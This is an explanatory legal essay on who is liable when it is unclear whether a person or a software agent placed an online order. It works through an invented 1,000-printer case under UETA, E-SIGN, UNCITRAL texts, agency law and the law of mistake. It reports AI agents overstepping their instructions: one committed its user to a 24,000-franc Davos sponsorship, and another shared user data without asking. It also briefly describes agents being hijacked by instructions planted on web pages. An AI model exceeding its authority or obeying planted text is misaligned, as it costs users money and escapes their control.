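# Legal liability when it is unclear whether a human or a software agent acted

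## When does it matter whether a person or software acted?

Liability is the legal duty to answer for an act, usually by paying for the loss it caused. Before a court can impose liability, someone has to connect the act to a person. For acts on a computer, the evidence often identifies only an account, a device or a network address. For decades that was usually good enough, because the account holder was the person most likely to have been at the keyboard. A software agent is a program that takes steps towards a goal, such as buying, posting or trading, without a person approving each one. Agents have weakened the inference because they often work through the same account as the person they serve. Authorship is unclear when the evidence does not show whether a person or software chose or performed the act. This uncertainty matters only under some legal rules, because others give the same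 result either way.

Take an invented case. At 2:14 a.m. an account at an online office supplier orders 1,000 printers at $200 each. The account belongs to a woman who needed ten, and her software agent uses it too, under the same password. The seller's ordering program accepts at once, charges a $20,000 deposit to her saved card and sends a confirmation, which she reads at breakfast. She had expected to spend $2,000, and the seller now expects $200,000. Four explanations fit the seller's records:

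- She typed the order herself, and either added two zeros by mistake or regretted it later.
- The agent followed her instructions. She had told it to buy 1,000, or to buy whatever quantity earned the largest discount.
- The agent went beyond her instructions. She had asked for ten, and it bought 1,000 to get a lower unit price.
- An intruder steered the account, with a stolen password or with text planted on a web page that the agent read and treated as a command.

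Software agents sometimes exceed their instructions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent's role in that deal was reasonably clear. In the printer case, the account's owner knows whether she typed the order, but the court has no evidence of it except her word.

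Disputes over whether a person or software acted become common once agents work for hours on a user's own accounts. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a current consumer example called a dot, an assistant that takes on continuing jobs. A dot might detect that the price of a recently bought television has dropped by $300, look up the shop's policy and, with the user's approval, ask for a refund. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security news article based on OpenAI's help pages, explains that a dot has its own browser on OpenAI's computers and can sign in to websites with the user's saved logins. The user approves a login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires.

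OpenAI designed dots to ask before making a payment or booking, and it leaves the most sensitive steps, such as transferring money, to the user. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that users can also monitor, stop or redirect background work in an activity view. Controls like these might well have caught the printer order. But they operate between the user and OpenAI, and the shop may see only a signed-in customer.

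### Four kinds of unclear authorship

In the printer order, the owner and her agent use the same password, so the seller's login record looks the same whichever of them placed the order. Banks already have this problem. In *Scoop*, a report for Axios, Mills (2026) wrote that software agents were entering accounts at major American banks with customers' permission and login details, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Many banks reportedly could not tell whether users were directing the activity. Mills relied largely on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Still, any system that relies on passwords alone has this difficulty, because a correct password shows only that whoever entered it had it.

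Better records would resolve much of the uncertainty about who acted, but they help less when human and software contributions are mixed together. Suppose the owner asked for ten printers, the agent replied that large orders cost much less per unit, she wrote back "fine, get the good price", and the agent settled on 1,000. People could read the whole exchange and still disagree about who decided on that number. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) go further in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, arguing that such contributions can be impossible to separate.

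An unknown or hijacked agent raises a different problem, because software clearly acted but it is unclear for whom. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call tying a program's act to a human principal "thin identification". They imagine a household that lets an AI assistant improve its internet connection. The assistant enlists a swarm of other agents, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. One agent in the chain approved a routing under a build number that nobody claims, and the small programs that probed the neighbouring networks shut down months ago.

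A hijacked agent follows a stranger's instructions even though its owner is known. Xcelcor notes that OpenAI's defences against instructions hidden on web pages reduce the risk of hijacking but do not eliminate it. One bank executive told Mills about struggling to distinguish an agent authorised by a customer from one that had gone rogue.

People may also deliberately disguise whether a person or software acted. Fraudsters, for example, use language models to impersonate people or trusted businesses. Conversely, an owner who typed 1,000 and regrets it has a motive to blame her agent. If the law excused people from their agents' errors, that excuse would be worth $198,000 to her. Arbel and colleagues expect even innocent users and developers to prefer that their agents' acts be hard to trace, because they may have to pay for the acts that can be traced.

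### The parties and the legal terms

Attribution means legally treating an act as a particular person's. Under section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, an electronic order is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. When a program sent the order, a court must still decide what counts as the person's act.

She is the user, the person on whose instructions or account the software agent acts. The developer is whoever built the agent or the model inside it. A deployer is a business or other organisation that uses a software agent in its dealings with others. The seller is a deployer if it uses one to accept orders while its staff are asleep. A company that ran its own purchasing agent would be both deployer and user.

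Lawyers used the word "agent" long before programmers did, to mean a person or organisation with authority to act for another, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), drawn from an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents.

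If the owner had sent a human assistant to buy the printers, the assistant would have been her legal agent. If she had told the assistant to buy ten, the assistant would have had no actual authority to buy 1,000, because actual authority covers only what the assistant reasonably believes she wants. She could still owe the seller the full price through apparent authority if her own words or conduct had led the seller to reasonably believe that the assistant could place such an order.

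A program cannot consent in this sense. Powell explains in an article on AI and legal personhood that only a person can be a principal or a legal agent, and that the Restatement treats computer programs as mere instruments of the person using them. Writers on AI still often call the person behind a software agent its principal, meaning the person or organisation for whom an act is done. In that looser sense, the owner is the principal for whatever her program orders for her.

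The distinction begins to matter when somebody commits a tort, a civil wrong such as fraud or negligence. Suppose the assistant is the owner's employee and lies to the seller about the owner's credit to get the larger order through. If the lie fell within the scope of the job, the owner is liable even if she knew nothing about it. This is called vicarious liability, which holds one person responsible for another's wrong because of their relationship. The test depends partly on the employee's purpose, since the American Law Institute excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve the employer at all. If software wrote the same lie, there is no employee, and it is doubtful that there is a purpose to examine. A court would have to extend the doctrine by analogy or find a person who was at fault.

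Strict liability does not require fault. If one of the printers has a manufacturing defect and sets fire to the owner's office, the manufacturer will generally have to pay, however careful it was. The developer of an agent that turns an order for ten printers into one for 1,000 is much less certain to be strictly liable, partly because American product liability law mostly covers injury and damaged property, and the owner has only lost money.

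The distinction matters far more in securities fraud, which requires a guilty state of mind (scienter), meaning intent or, in many courts, recklessness. Suppose the owner holds shares in the printer manufacturer and places the order to inflate its reported sales, planning to sell her shares and then cancel the order. Her purpose makes the scheme a fraud. If her agent arrived at the same plan without her knowledge, perhaps no person had the required state of mind.

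### Which answers change

The table gives rough starting answers under American law. Several of them have exceptions, and some are in active dispute.

| Question | She typed it | The agent followed instructions | The agent went beyond them | An intruder steered the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does automation alone make the order void? | No | No | No | No |
| Can the seller sue the software agent itself? | No | No | No | No |
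| Does the order bind the owner? | Yes, unless the law of mistake releases her | Yes | Probably, but she can dispute it | Usually not |
| Did she authorise the card payment? | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Usually not |
| If the seller bans software agents, did anyone enter its site without permission? | No | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| Whose carelessness might a court examine? | Hers | Hers | Hers and the developer's | Hers, the developer's and the seller's |
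| Whose state of mind could supply scienter? | Hers | Hers | Perhaps nobody's | The intruder's |

The parties don't need to find out what happened at 2:14 to answer the top two questions. For the contract question, it matters a great deal whether a stranger placed the order, but fairly little whether the owner or her program did. Under computer access law, the difference between the owner and her program can matter. The owner's own visit to the site is lawful, but an identical visit by her program may not be, even if she asked for it and it bought exactly what she wanted.

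When nobody can establish the facts, the burden of proof decides the case. A seller suing for the price ordinarily bears this burden, which in most civil suits means persuading the court that the claim is more likely than not to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge finds all four explanations equally likely. If the law binds the owner to her own orders and to her agent's, whether or not the agent followed her instructions, three of the explanations make her liable. The seller has then shown a 75 per cent probability of liability and wins, even though nobody knows what happened. If the law bound her only to orders that she typed, the probability would be 25 per cent and the seller would lose. Judges do not calculate like this, but the wording of the rule can help the seller more than another month of forensic work.

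### Three legal tools

The law can treat human and software acts alike, for instance by holding owners liable for any order that they or their programs place. California's AB 316 takes this approach to one defence. According to Yao, it prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Such rules are easy to apply and remove the incentive to blame the software. But if a rule like this also covered orders placed by an intruder, the owner would have to pay for them.

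A court can also presume that the account holder placed the order and leave her to prove otherwise. How fair this is depends on who has access to the evidence. If the agent ran on the developer's computers, any proof that somebody hijacked it is probably there too. If the account holder cannot realistically get that proof, the presumption in practice makes her liable. A presumption against the developer would at least give it a reason to produce the evidence.

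The remaining tool is to require an interaction log, a time-stamped record of instructions, approvals and software actions. Yao makes this log the main evidence in tort cases, so that a court can look for the point where the agent left its authorised task. In the printer case, a reliable log might show that the owner asked for ten at 9 p.m. and that the agent changed the quantity five hours later.

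A record of whether a person or software acted would not necessarily show who should pay. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can establish that an agent existed and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorized it. They call this the "legal attribution gap" and propose a registry that would link each agent to an identified legal person. Unregistered agents would remain a problem, as would lost or altered logs. A duty to keep records therefore needs a consequence for missing records, and the obvious candidate is a presumption against whoever should have kept them.

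## How do electronic transaction statutes attribute an act?

The owner of the office-supply account can contest the bill for 1,000 printers in two ways. She can argue that there is no contract because nobody looked at the order before the seller's program accepted it, or that the order was not hers. American legislators ruled out the first argument around 2000. She can still make the second, because the statutes treat a program's act as its user's but don't establish that she or her program placed the order.

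The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for the states, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, with official comments. New York is the only state that has not adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. Some states changed very little. For example, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* copies the model's section 14 almost word for word.

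UETA was meant to help businesses move to electronic records by removing older requirements for paper and ink, without rewriting contract law. It leaves most questions of attribution and mistake to existing law. It covers only parties who have agreed to deal electronically, although a court can infer that agreement from their conduct.

### Software as a tool

UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used independently to start or respond to an action, without review or action by an individual. In an automated transaction, no individual reviews the acts or records of at least one party in the ordinary course. The commissioners gave the example of an online bookshop whose computer takes and confirms a customer's order. In another example, a carmaker's computer orders parts under preset conditions and the supplier's computer confirms the order. The printer purchase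 is therefore an automated transaction whether a person or a program placed the order, because the seller's program accepted it while the staff were asleep.

Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent, such as by clicking a button that she knows will complete the purchase. The seller can rely on the first rule if the owner's agent ordered the printers and on the second if the owner typed the order herself, so it doesn't have to find out which happened.

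Contracts are supposed to rest on people's intentions. Even if nobody intended anything at 2:14 a.m., the commissioners wrote that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". A shop that sets up a program to accept orders has, in effect, decided in advance to accept them. In their comment on the definition, the commissioners called an electronic agent a tool of the person who employs it. They reasoned that a tool has no will of its own, so its employer is generally responsible for the results.

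### Proving whose act it was

The commissioners used three purchase orders to illustrate section 9's test of whether an order was the person's act. In the first, the buyer types her name on an emailed order. In the second, her employee types it with her authority. In the third, the order is issued by her computer, which she has programmed to buy goods when it receives inventory information "within particular parameters". Their comment treats the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own, so nobody can attribute an order to the machine instead of the person who operates or programs it.

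If the owner typed the printer order, it exactly matches the commissioners' example of an emailed order. If her agent placed it as instructed, their example of a programmed computer fits closely. If she asked for ten printers and the agent bought 1,000, none of their examples quite fits, because the employee had authority and the computer stayed within its parameters. The general statement about tools still favours the seller.

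The seller can prove that the order was the owner's act "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure works. Under UETA, a security procedure is any method of verifying who sent a record or whether someone altered it, including a cryptographic system, a phone call, a PIN or a mother's maiden name. The commissioners chose not to attach a presumption to any of these. A procedure's strength affects only the weight of the evidence, so a judge should find a cryptographic key more convincing than a maiden name. The commissioners thought that a business might need such evidence to defeat a claim that a hacker had intervened.

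The contents of a message or the parties' past dealings may also identify the sender, and evidence of forgery may rebut the identification. The printer order included the owner's delivery address and saved card, which helps the seller's case. The owner would have a stronger case if all her earlier orders were for ten printers or fewer.

The login is weak evidence of who acted, since the owner, her agent and a thief would all use the same password. A cryptographic key would make theft less likely, but if the owner shared it with her agent, it wouldn't show which of them acted. The seller doesn't need to know which if section 9 attributes both their acts to the owner, but it does need to rule out a thief.

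A stronger key helps against an intruder who would have needed to steal it, but not against one who planted text on a web page for the agent to read, because the order then comes from the owner's agent with genuine credentials. On a literal reading of the comments, the owner is bound because her tool placed the order. She could argue that a tool controlled by a stranger is no longer acting as hers. Section 9 leaves room for that argument, but the comments discuss hackers only as people whom a security procedure might rule out.

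The same commissioners were drafting a much harsher rule in 1999, for a companion statute on software and digital information, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA). Cem Kaner, in *E-Commerce Provisions in the UCITA and UETA*, compared the drafts after attending meetings on both. Suppose a buyer and seller had agreed to identify each other by digital keys, and a thief placed an order with the buyer's key. Under draft UCITA the buyer was liable unless she could prove three things about the thief:

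- She had never entrusted the thief with authority to act for her.
- The thief had not gained access to her transmitting facilities.
- The thief had not obtained the information used from a source under her control.

To prove any of this, she would first have to find out who had used the key and how they got it. "If the crime is unsolved, you lose," Kaner wrote. He preferred UETA's lack of a presumption, but would have gone further by placing much of the risk on the businesses that choose the security procedures, since they are the ones who can improve them.

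Parties can adopt UCITA's approach by contract. Under section 9 of UETA, the effect of an attributed record depends partly on the parties' agreement, and the commissioners expected parties to agree on security procedures. A shop's terms might make the account holder responsible for every order placed with her password. Contract and consumer law determine whether that term binds a consumer. Separate payment statutes govern security procedures between banks and their customers.

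### The federal condition and New York

Congress passed its own statute, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), in June 2000. The act's provision on electronic agents, section 7001(h) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2011), bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

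E-SIGN does not define its condition that an act be "legally attributable" to a person. Section 7001(b) preserves other legal rules about people's rights and obligations, except those requiring writing, signatures or paper. According to the software company TinyFish, the Senate report on an earlier version of the bill left attribution to judge-made common law. The condition therefore does not help the printer seller prove who placed the order. Once the seller has connected the order to the owner in some other way, the owner cannot object simply because the order was automated.

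A state that adopts UETA in its 1999 form can displace section 7001 for purposes of state law, so in most states the seller would start with section 9 of UETA. Its drafters did not intend that section to change existing rules of attribution. Under either statute, a court applies older law about agency, contracts and evidence.

The federal definition of an electronic agent also specifies that human review must be missing "at the time of the action or response". If the owner told her agent on Monday to buy printers whenever the price fell, and it placed an order on Thursday, she hasn't reviewed that order. If the agent fills a basket and waits for her to approve it, her approval is an ordinary human act, and the seller hardly needs the electronic-agent rules.

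New York's Electronic Signatures and Records Act gives electronic records the same force as other records but, as Proskauer points out, neither provides for electronic agents nor prohibits them. New York courts have treated the statute as consistent with E-SIGN, so Proskauer suggests that a court there might apply section 7001(h) directly or look to UETA for guidance. In New York, too, the printer contract would probably survive the objection about human review, but on less explicit authority.

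### Attribution in the United Nations texts

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has used "attribution" in two senses. Its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which helped to shape UETA, has a rule for disputes about whether a message came from its supposed sender. Under that rule, the recipient may be entitled to rely on a message even when it is proved that an unauthorised person sent it (UNCITRAL, 2025). The rule therefore allocates some of the risk of impersonation.

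The 2005 UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts has no equivalent rule. Article 12 protects contracts made through automated message systems from the objection that no human reviewed the individual steps. Article 14 deals with a person's typing errors.

UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 as a template for national legislation. Article 7 has a rule on attribution, which here means connecting a system's output to a person instead of to the system itself. UNCITRAL expressly excluded authentication, the task of verifying who generated or sent a message. Article 7 therefore helps to identify the person behind an automated system when everyone agrees that the system ordered the printers, but a court has to look elsewhere to decide whether the owner, her agent or a thief used the account.

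Article 7 attributes a system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If there is none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. UNCITRAL meant the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. The factors listed in the guide are who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters, who benefited, the nature of the contract, and trade practice. The user doesn't have to know about each step the system takes.

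UNCITRAL's *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) explained that using a system for a purpose presupposed some awareness or expectation of how it operates, and a degree of control. The published guide omits that explanation and keeps control only as one factor among several. This probably makes it easier to attribute an order to a user who has little idea how her agent works.

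The Model Law also allows for systems that are run by third parties and whose programming the contracting parties barely control, which describes most consumer agents. Earlier UNCITRAL texts assumed that a contracting party, or someone on its behalf, programmed or operated the system. The Model Law does not affect any claim the user may have against the provider.

An unexpected result is not enough by itself to defeat attribution under article 7, so the owner could not disown the order merely because her agent surprised her. Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, offers a limited way out. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the seller cannot rely on the order if both of these conditions hold:

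- The owner could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The seller knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that she did not expect it.

Article 8 covers systems that work as designed but produce unexpected results, as well as programming errors, transmission errors and interference by third parties. It could therefore apply to an agent that read planted text. The owner has a good case on the first condition if she only asked for ten printers, and a much weaker one if she told the agent to pursue the largest discount. On the second, an order 100 times larger than usual might have put the seller on notice, unless it routinely sells in bulk. If the seller had no reason for suspicion, article 8 gives the owner no relief, even if she was not at fault. UNCITRAL declined to include any presumption or allocate the burden of proof, so the question of who loses when these facts remain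 unknown is left to national law.

### Agents that choose their own means

UETA's drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its "preset programming". But they wrote in a comment that, within the useful life of the statute, artificial intelligence might produce agents that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", learn from experience and modify their own instructions. They added that courts might then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to take account of these abilities, but the comment gives no guidance on how.

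TinyFish describes a preliminary working-group memorandum, submitted to UETA's drafters before they finished, that proposed treating an agent's operations as its user's acts. The user would have kept defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". UETA as approved contains no such list. Section 9 gives some of the same protection when a thief steals a password, because the thief's order was never the owner's act. Section 10 and the law of mistake cover most malfunctions and determine when someone can escape a contract that software has made.

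Unpredictable operation is the hardest of the four. The case for a defence is that the user of a stock-ordering program can find out what it will do, while the user of an agent built on a language model often can't. But people buy such agents because the software works out for itself how to do a job. If unpredictability were a complete defence, a user could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones, and the seller would have no practical way to check the user's story. TinyFish cites the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin, who argue that contract law depends on what people outwardly communicate, so a principal who puts an AI agent to work cannot escape liability by pleading ignorance of what it did.

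The idea that intention comes from "programing and use" fits today's agents less well. In the carmaker example, the company that uses the ordering program also decides when it should buy. An ordinary user today writes a sentence or two, and a developer has determined nearly everything else about how the agent behaves. Proskauer notes that a developer could program an agent to favour a partner shop even when another shop would be better value for the user. Programming and use would then reflect the intentions of two different parties, the developer and the user. UNCITRAL avoided having to choose between them by referring only to the person who uses the system.

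Even an agent working only for its user may take steps that the user never considered. TinyFish reports a controlled study, accepted for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, in which researchers told an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent also agreed, without asking, to share the user's data for personalised advertising, because it concluded that this was necessary. The user plainly intended to subscribe, but we can say she intended to share her data only if we assume she meant the agent to do whatever the task seemed to require.

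Case law about fixed programs offers limited help here. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that algorithms had made at roughly 250 times the market rate. TinyFish recounts that the court decided what the parties knew by looking, in effect, at what the programmer knew, since a deterministic program does only what its programmer put into it. The court limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The programmer of a language-model agent may not know about a particular purchase, or even that the shop exists.

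The tool comments contain two justifications. One is that the user intended the result, because she set up the program to produce it. The other is that whoever employs a tool should answer for what it does. For fixed programs, both usually lead to the same answer. For agents that choose their own means, the claim about intention is often a fiction, but the claim about responsibility remains sound. A court could reasonably attribute the order for 1,000 printers to the owner, without pretending that she wanted them, because she put the agent to work and the seller relied on an order that looked ordinary.

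Kerr (1999), in *Spirits in the Material World*, proposed an approach based on agency law instead. Its advantage is that agency law already distinguishes actual from apparent authority to deal with agents that exceed their instructions. But apparent authority fits awkwardly if the seller doesn't know that an agent is involved, because the seller believes the owner herself is ordering.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes protocols that can communicate the limits of an agent's authority to the other party. If the seller's system had received a limit of ten printers and still accepted an order for 1,000, the owner would have a much stronger case under both agency law and article 8.

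Businesses can also settle these questions by contract while they wait for legislation. The European Law Institute, a legal reform organisation, is preparing model terms with UNCITRAL. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) wrote the draft of 28 May 2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, which the Institute had not adopted. They found no uniform definition of an "unexpected outcome", so they offer three. An outcome could be unexpected if it falls outside the contract's limits, if the parties could not reasonably have expected it, or if it departs from the settings or objectives the user chose in accordance with the contract.

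The choice of test can decide the case. Suppose a buyer and seller agree that their agents may trade up to 5,000 printers at a time, and the buyer sets her agent to order ten, but it orders 1,000. The order is clearly unexpected under the buyer's settings but not under the contract's limits, and the parties could argue either way under a test of reasonable expectations. A seller would probably prefer the contract's limits because it can read them, while only the buyer's side may have a record of what she told her agent.

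## When can a person escape a contract made by software?

Even if the law treats the order for 1,000 printers as the account owner's act, she may be able to cancel it. In the United States, her chances depend partly on whether she or her software agent made the error, because a special right to cancel covers only errors people make themselves. She may therefore do better by admitting to a typing error than by blaming her agent.

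### Errors at the keyboard

Section 10(2) of UETA protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent. She can avoid the effect of the mistaken order if the electronic agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. When she learns of the error, she must also meet three conditions:

- She promptly tells the other party about the error and that she did not intend to be bound.
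- She takes reasonable steps to return whatever she received, or to destroy it if the other party tells her to.
- She has not used it or received any benefit or value from it.

If the owner typed 1,000 when she meant ten, she has a good case. The seller's program accepted the order at once, before she read the confirmation at breakfast. She can cancel by writing to the seller that morning, before any printers arrive. She would have to show that she meant ten, and a history of small orders would help. If she ordered 1,000 deliberately and then changed her mind, she made no error and section 10(2) does not apply.

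The seller could have prevented this cheaply. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws suggested a screen that shows the order again for the buyer to approve, or a return message that she must accept before the purchase is complete. Either would give her an opportunity to correct the error, so section 10(2) would no longer apply. The commissioners limited the rule to dealings with machines because two people can more easily resolve a mistake before anyone acts on it, while a program may already have shipped the goods. They also barred the parties from varying the rule by agreement, so the seller cannot use a waiver in its terms as a substitute for such a check.

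A buyer could easily meet the condition about benefits for a pallet of unopened printers. Meeting it is harder for information, since the commissioners considered mere access to information a benefit. The condition also rules out cancellation if what was delivered changes in value before the buyer can first return it, so someone who bought 1,000 units of a cryptocurrency by mistake might have no remedy under this rule.

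### Errors by the buyer's own agent

Section 10(2) does not help the owner if she asked for ten printers and her agent ordered 1,000. The commissioners called an electronic agent's error a "system error" and left it mainly to the general law of mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests a broader reading, under which individuals may avoid purchases made by their shopping agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. This reading would give the makers of agents a strong reason to add confirmation prompts, but it is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires an error "made by the individual".

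Sometimes it is unclear whose agent the buyer is dealing with. The Future of Privacy Forum describes Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature, which sends a customer's payment and delivery details to other merchants. A customer who types the wrong quantity could argue that she was dealing with Amazon's electronic agent, not her own. But section 10(2) seems to be written for contracts with the business that operates the electronic agent, and here the contract is with the merchant.

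Section 10(1) covers both human and software errors, but only if the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors. If one party follows the procedure and the other does not, the first can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. Suppose the owner and the seller had agreed that the seller's program would hold any order above 100 units until the owner entered a code. If the program skipped this step, the owner could try to cancel the order without proving who chose the number.

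The seller would reply that section 10 covers only changes and errors in transmission, and that the order arrived exactly as the agent sent it. In one of the commissioners' examples, which is close to the printer case, a buyer sends an order for 100 widgets and the buyer's own computer system changes it to 1,000. But the widget buyer addressed an order for 100 to the seller, whereas the printer owner only instructed her agent.

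If the parties did not agree on such a procedure, the owner has to rely on the general law of mistake. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary that the commissioners used in drafting section 10, allows a party to avoid a contract because of her own mistake only if the mistake concerns a basic assumption of the contract, materially affects the exchange to her disadvantage, and is not a risk she bears. The other party must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair.

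The seller could dispute nearly all of this. The Restatement defines a mistake as a false belief about existing facts, which excludes wrong predictions. When the owner went to bed, she expected her agent to order ten printers, which sounds like a prediction. Her best reply is that if the law treats the agent's order as her own, a court should compare that order with what she wanted, as it would if she had mistyped an order herself.

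The seller would also argue that the owner took the risk. A party bears the risk of a mistake if she knows that her knowledge is limited but treats it as sufficient. An owner who gives an agent a saved card and no spending limit seems to do this. Andrew Lee, the founder of the agent company Tasklet, told CBS News that agents are "fundamentally hard to trust" and that his company does not recommend them for shopping. A seller could quote such warnings against the owner, although the argument would be weaker if the developer had advertised its agent as a careful shopper.

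The buyer's strongest argument is probably that the order was so large that the seller had reason to know it was a mistake. This argument is weaker against a seller that routinely sells in bulk, as it would be under article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law.

The general law of mistake has an advantage over section 10(2) when nobody knows who acted. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she mistyped the order, a 40 per cent chance that her agent exceeded its instructions, and a 20 per cent chance that she wanted 1,000 printers and changed her mind. She fails under section 10(2), because she probably did not make the error herself. Under the general law, the judge can add the first two chances, making it 80 per cent likely that the order was a mistake. She would not need to prove whose mistake it was, but she would still have to prove the other requirements.

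### Authority and ratification

Agency law offers a different way to analyse an agent that exceeds its instructions. If a human assistant bought 1,000 printers without actual or apparent authority, the owner would owe nothing on the contract unless she ratified it.

Ratification means accepting an unauthorised act afterwards, so that it binds the principal as if she had authorised it from the start. She can ratify expressly or through conduct, such as using the goods, but generally only if she knows the important facts. She has to accept or reject the whole transaction. If she knows about the order and starts using ten of the 1,000 printers, the seller can argue that she has ratified the purchase of all of them.

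Whether these rules apply to software is disputed, because a program cannot consent to act for anyone and nobody can sue it. A human assistant who wrongly claims to have authority is usually liable for the seller's resulting loss, so the seller can sue the assistant even if the owner escapes the contract. If an unauthorised program placed the order, the seller would have to show that the owner or the developer was at fault, or bear the loss itself.

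Courts could borrow much of agency law without treating programs as people. Apparent authority depends on what the principal did and what the other party reasonably believed, and ratification depends on the principal's knowledge and conduct. Neither requires a finding about the agent's state of mind. Actual authority is harder to apply to software because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted. A court could instead ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instructions.

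The rival view is that courts do not need agency law, because contract law generally judges agreement by outward appearances. The owner's program sent an order in her name, and her private instruction to the program does not matter because the seller never saw it.

The two approaches often agree, since apparent authority also depends on appearances. They can diverge when the seller does not know an agent is involved, because an agency analysis might then release the owner even though the order looked normal. Judging by objective appearances seems fairer here, because the seller had no chance to ask about the agent's limits. Authority is a more useful concept when the seller knows it is dealing with software.

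### The Davos sponsorship

The dispute over Sebastian Heyneman's trip to Davos shows how these issues are distinct in practice. He had asked his software agent for a speaking slot or some meetings, and it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao, who takes the facts from Cade Metz's New York Times report of 19 March 2026, adds that the agent had contacted people connected to the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. Swiss law might have governed any contract, so what follows only illustrates how American principles would apply.

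Heyneman clearly authorised the agent to contact people and try to arrange access. Yao concludes that he did not authorise a major payment, but acknowledges that a user's approval of broad outreach can be read either way. A sponsorship is one way to get a speaking slot. On balance, Yao's conclusion seems right. A human assistant with the same instructions would almost certainly have asked before spending about $31,000, particularly since Heyneman was willing to settle for a few meetings.

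If the messages came from Heyneman's own address and gave no hint of software, the businessman could reasonably think that Heyneman had agreed to the price. If they came from a self-described AI assistant, he would need some reason to believe that Heyneman allowed it to commit money. Letting an agent negotiate is some evidence of that permission, but negotiating is different from signing, and a cautious person might have asked Heyneman to confirm.

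Heyneman's later conduct does not look much like ratification. He said that he could not pay, and ratification would have committed him to the full sponsorship. The much smaller sum he eventually paid to attend is easier to understand as a new bargain or a settlement. The organisers would have had a much better claim to the rest if he had knowingly accepted the sponsor's benefits. They also had leverage outside contract law, because they controlled admission.

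Section 10(2) of UETA would not have helped Heyneman even if American law had applied. It covers errors a person makes while dealing with the other side's electronic agent. Heyneman made no such error himself, and a person negotiated for the other side. Yao would make the developer liable in tort for allowing a large financial commitment without a confirmation step. That might cover Heyneman's loss, but it would not determine whether he owed the organisers 24,000 francs.

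### Trades at 250 times the market price

The businessman in the Davos case could read the messages and wonder about them, but when programs deal with each other, the parties might not learn of a mistake until after the contract is formed. The best-known judgment on this problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, meaning it continually placed buy and sell orders so that others could trade. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update its trading program. The program could no longer obtain prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders for trades between the cryptocurrencies ether and bitcoin. Over the next six days, the existing orders dwindled.

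B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that normally set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost all of the program and included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, so that the program could keep running if it found too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April the shortage of orders caused the exchange's software to treat two customers, who were trading with borrowed ether, as at risk of being unable to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, compared with roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

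Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which applies when only one party to a contract is mistaken. It argued that the two customers believed they were buying at close to the market price and that B2C2 knew, or should have known, that this was a mistake.

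The court rejected the defence by four votes to one. The majority held that the customers had made no mistake about the terms, since both programs had worked as designed and arrived at a definite price. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would function properly. In Singapore's common law, this defence makes a contract void only if the mistake is about a term and the other party actually knows of it. Equity, a more flexible body of law, can also give relief if the other party should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. The majority did not decide whether equity requires a mistake about a term, because B2C2 had no reason to know of the mistake and had not acted unconscionably.

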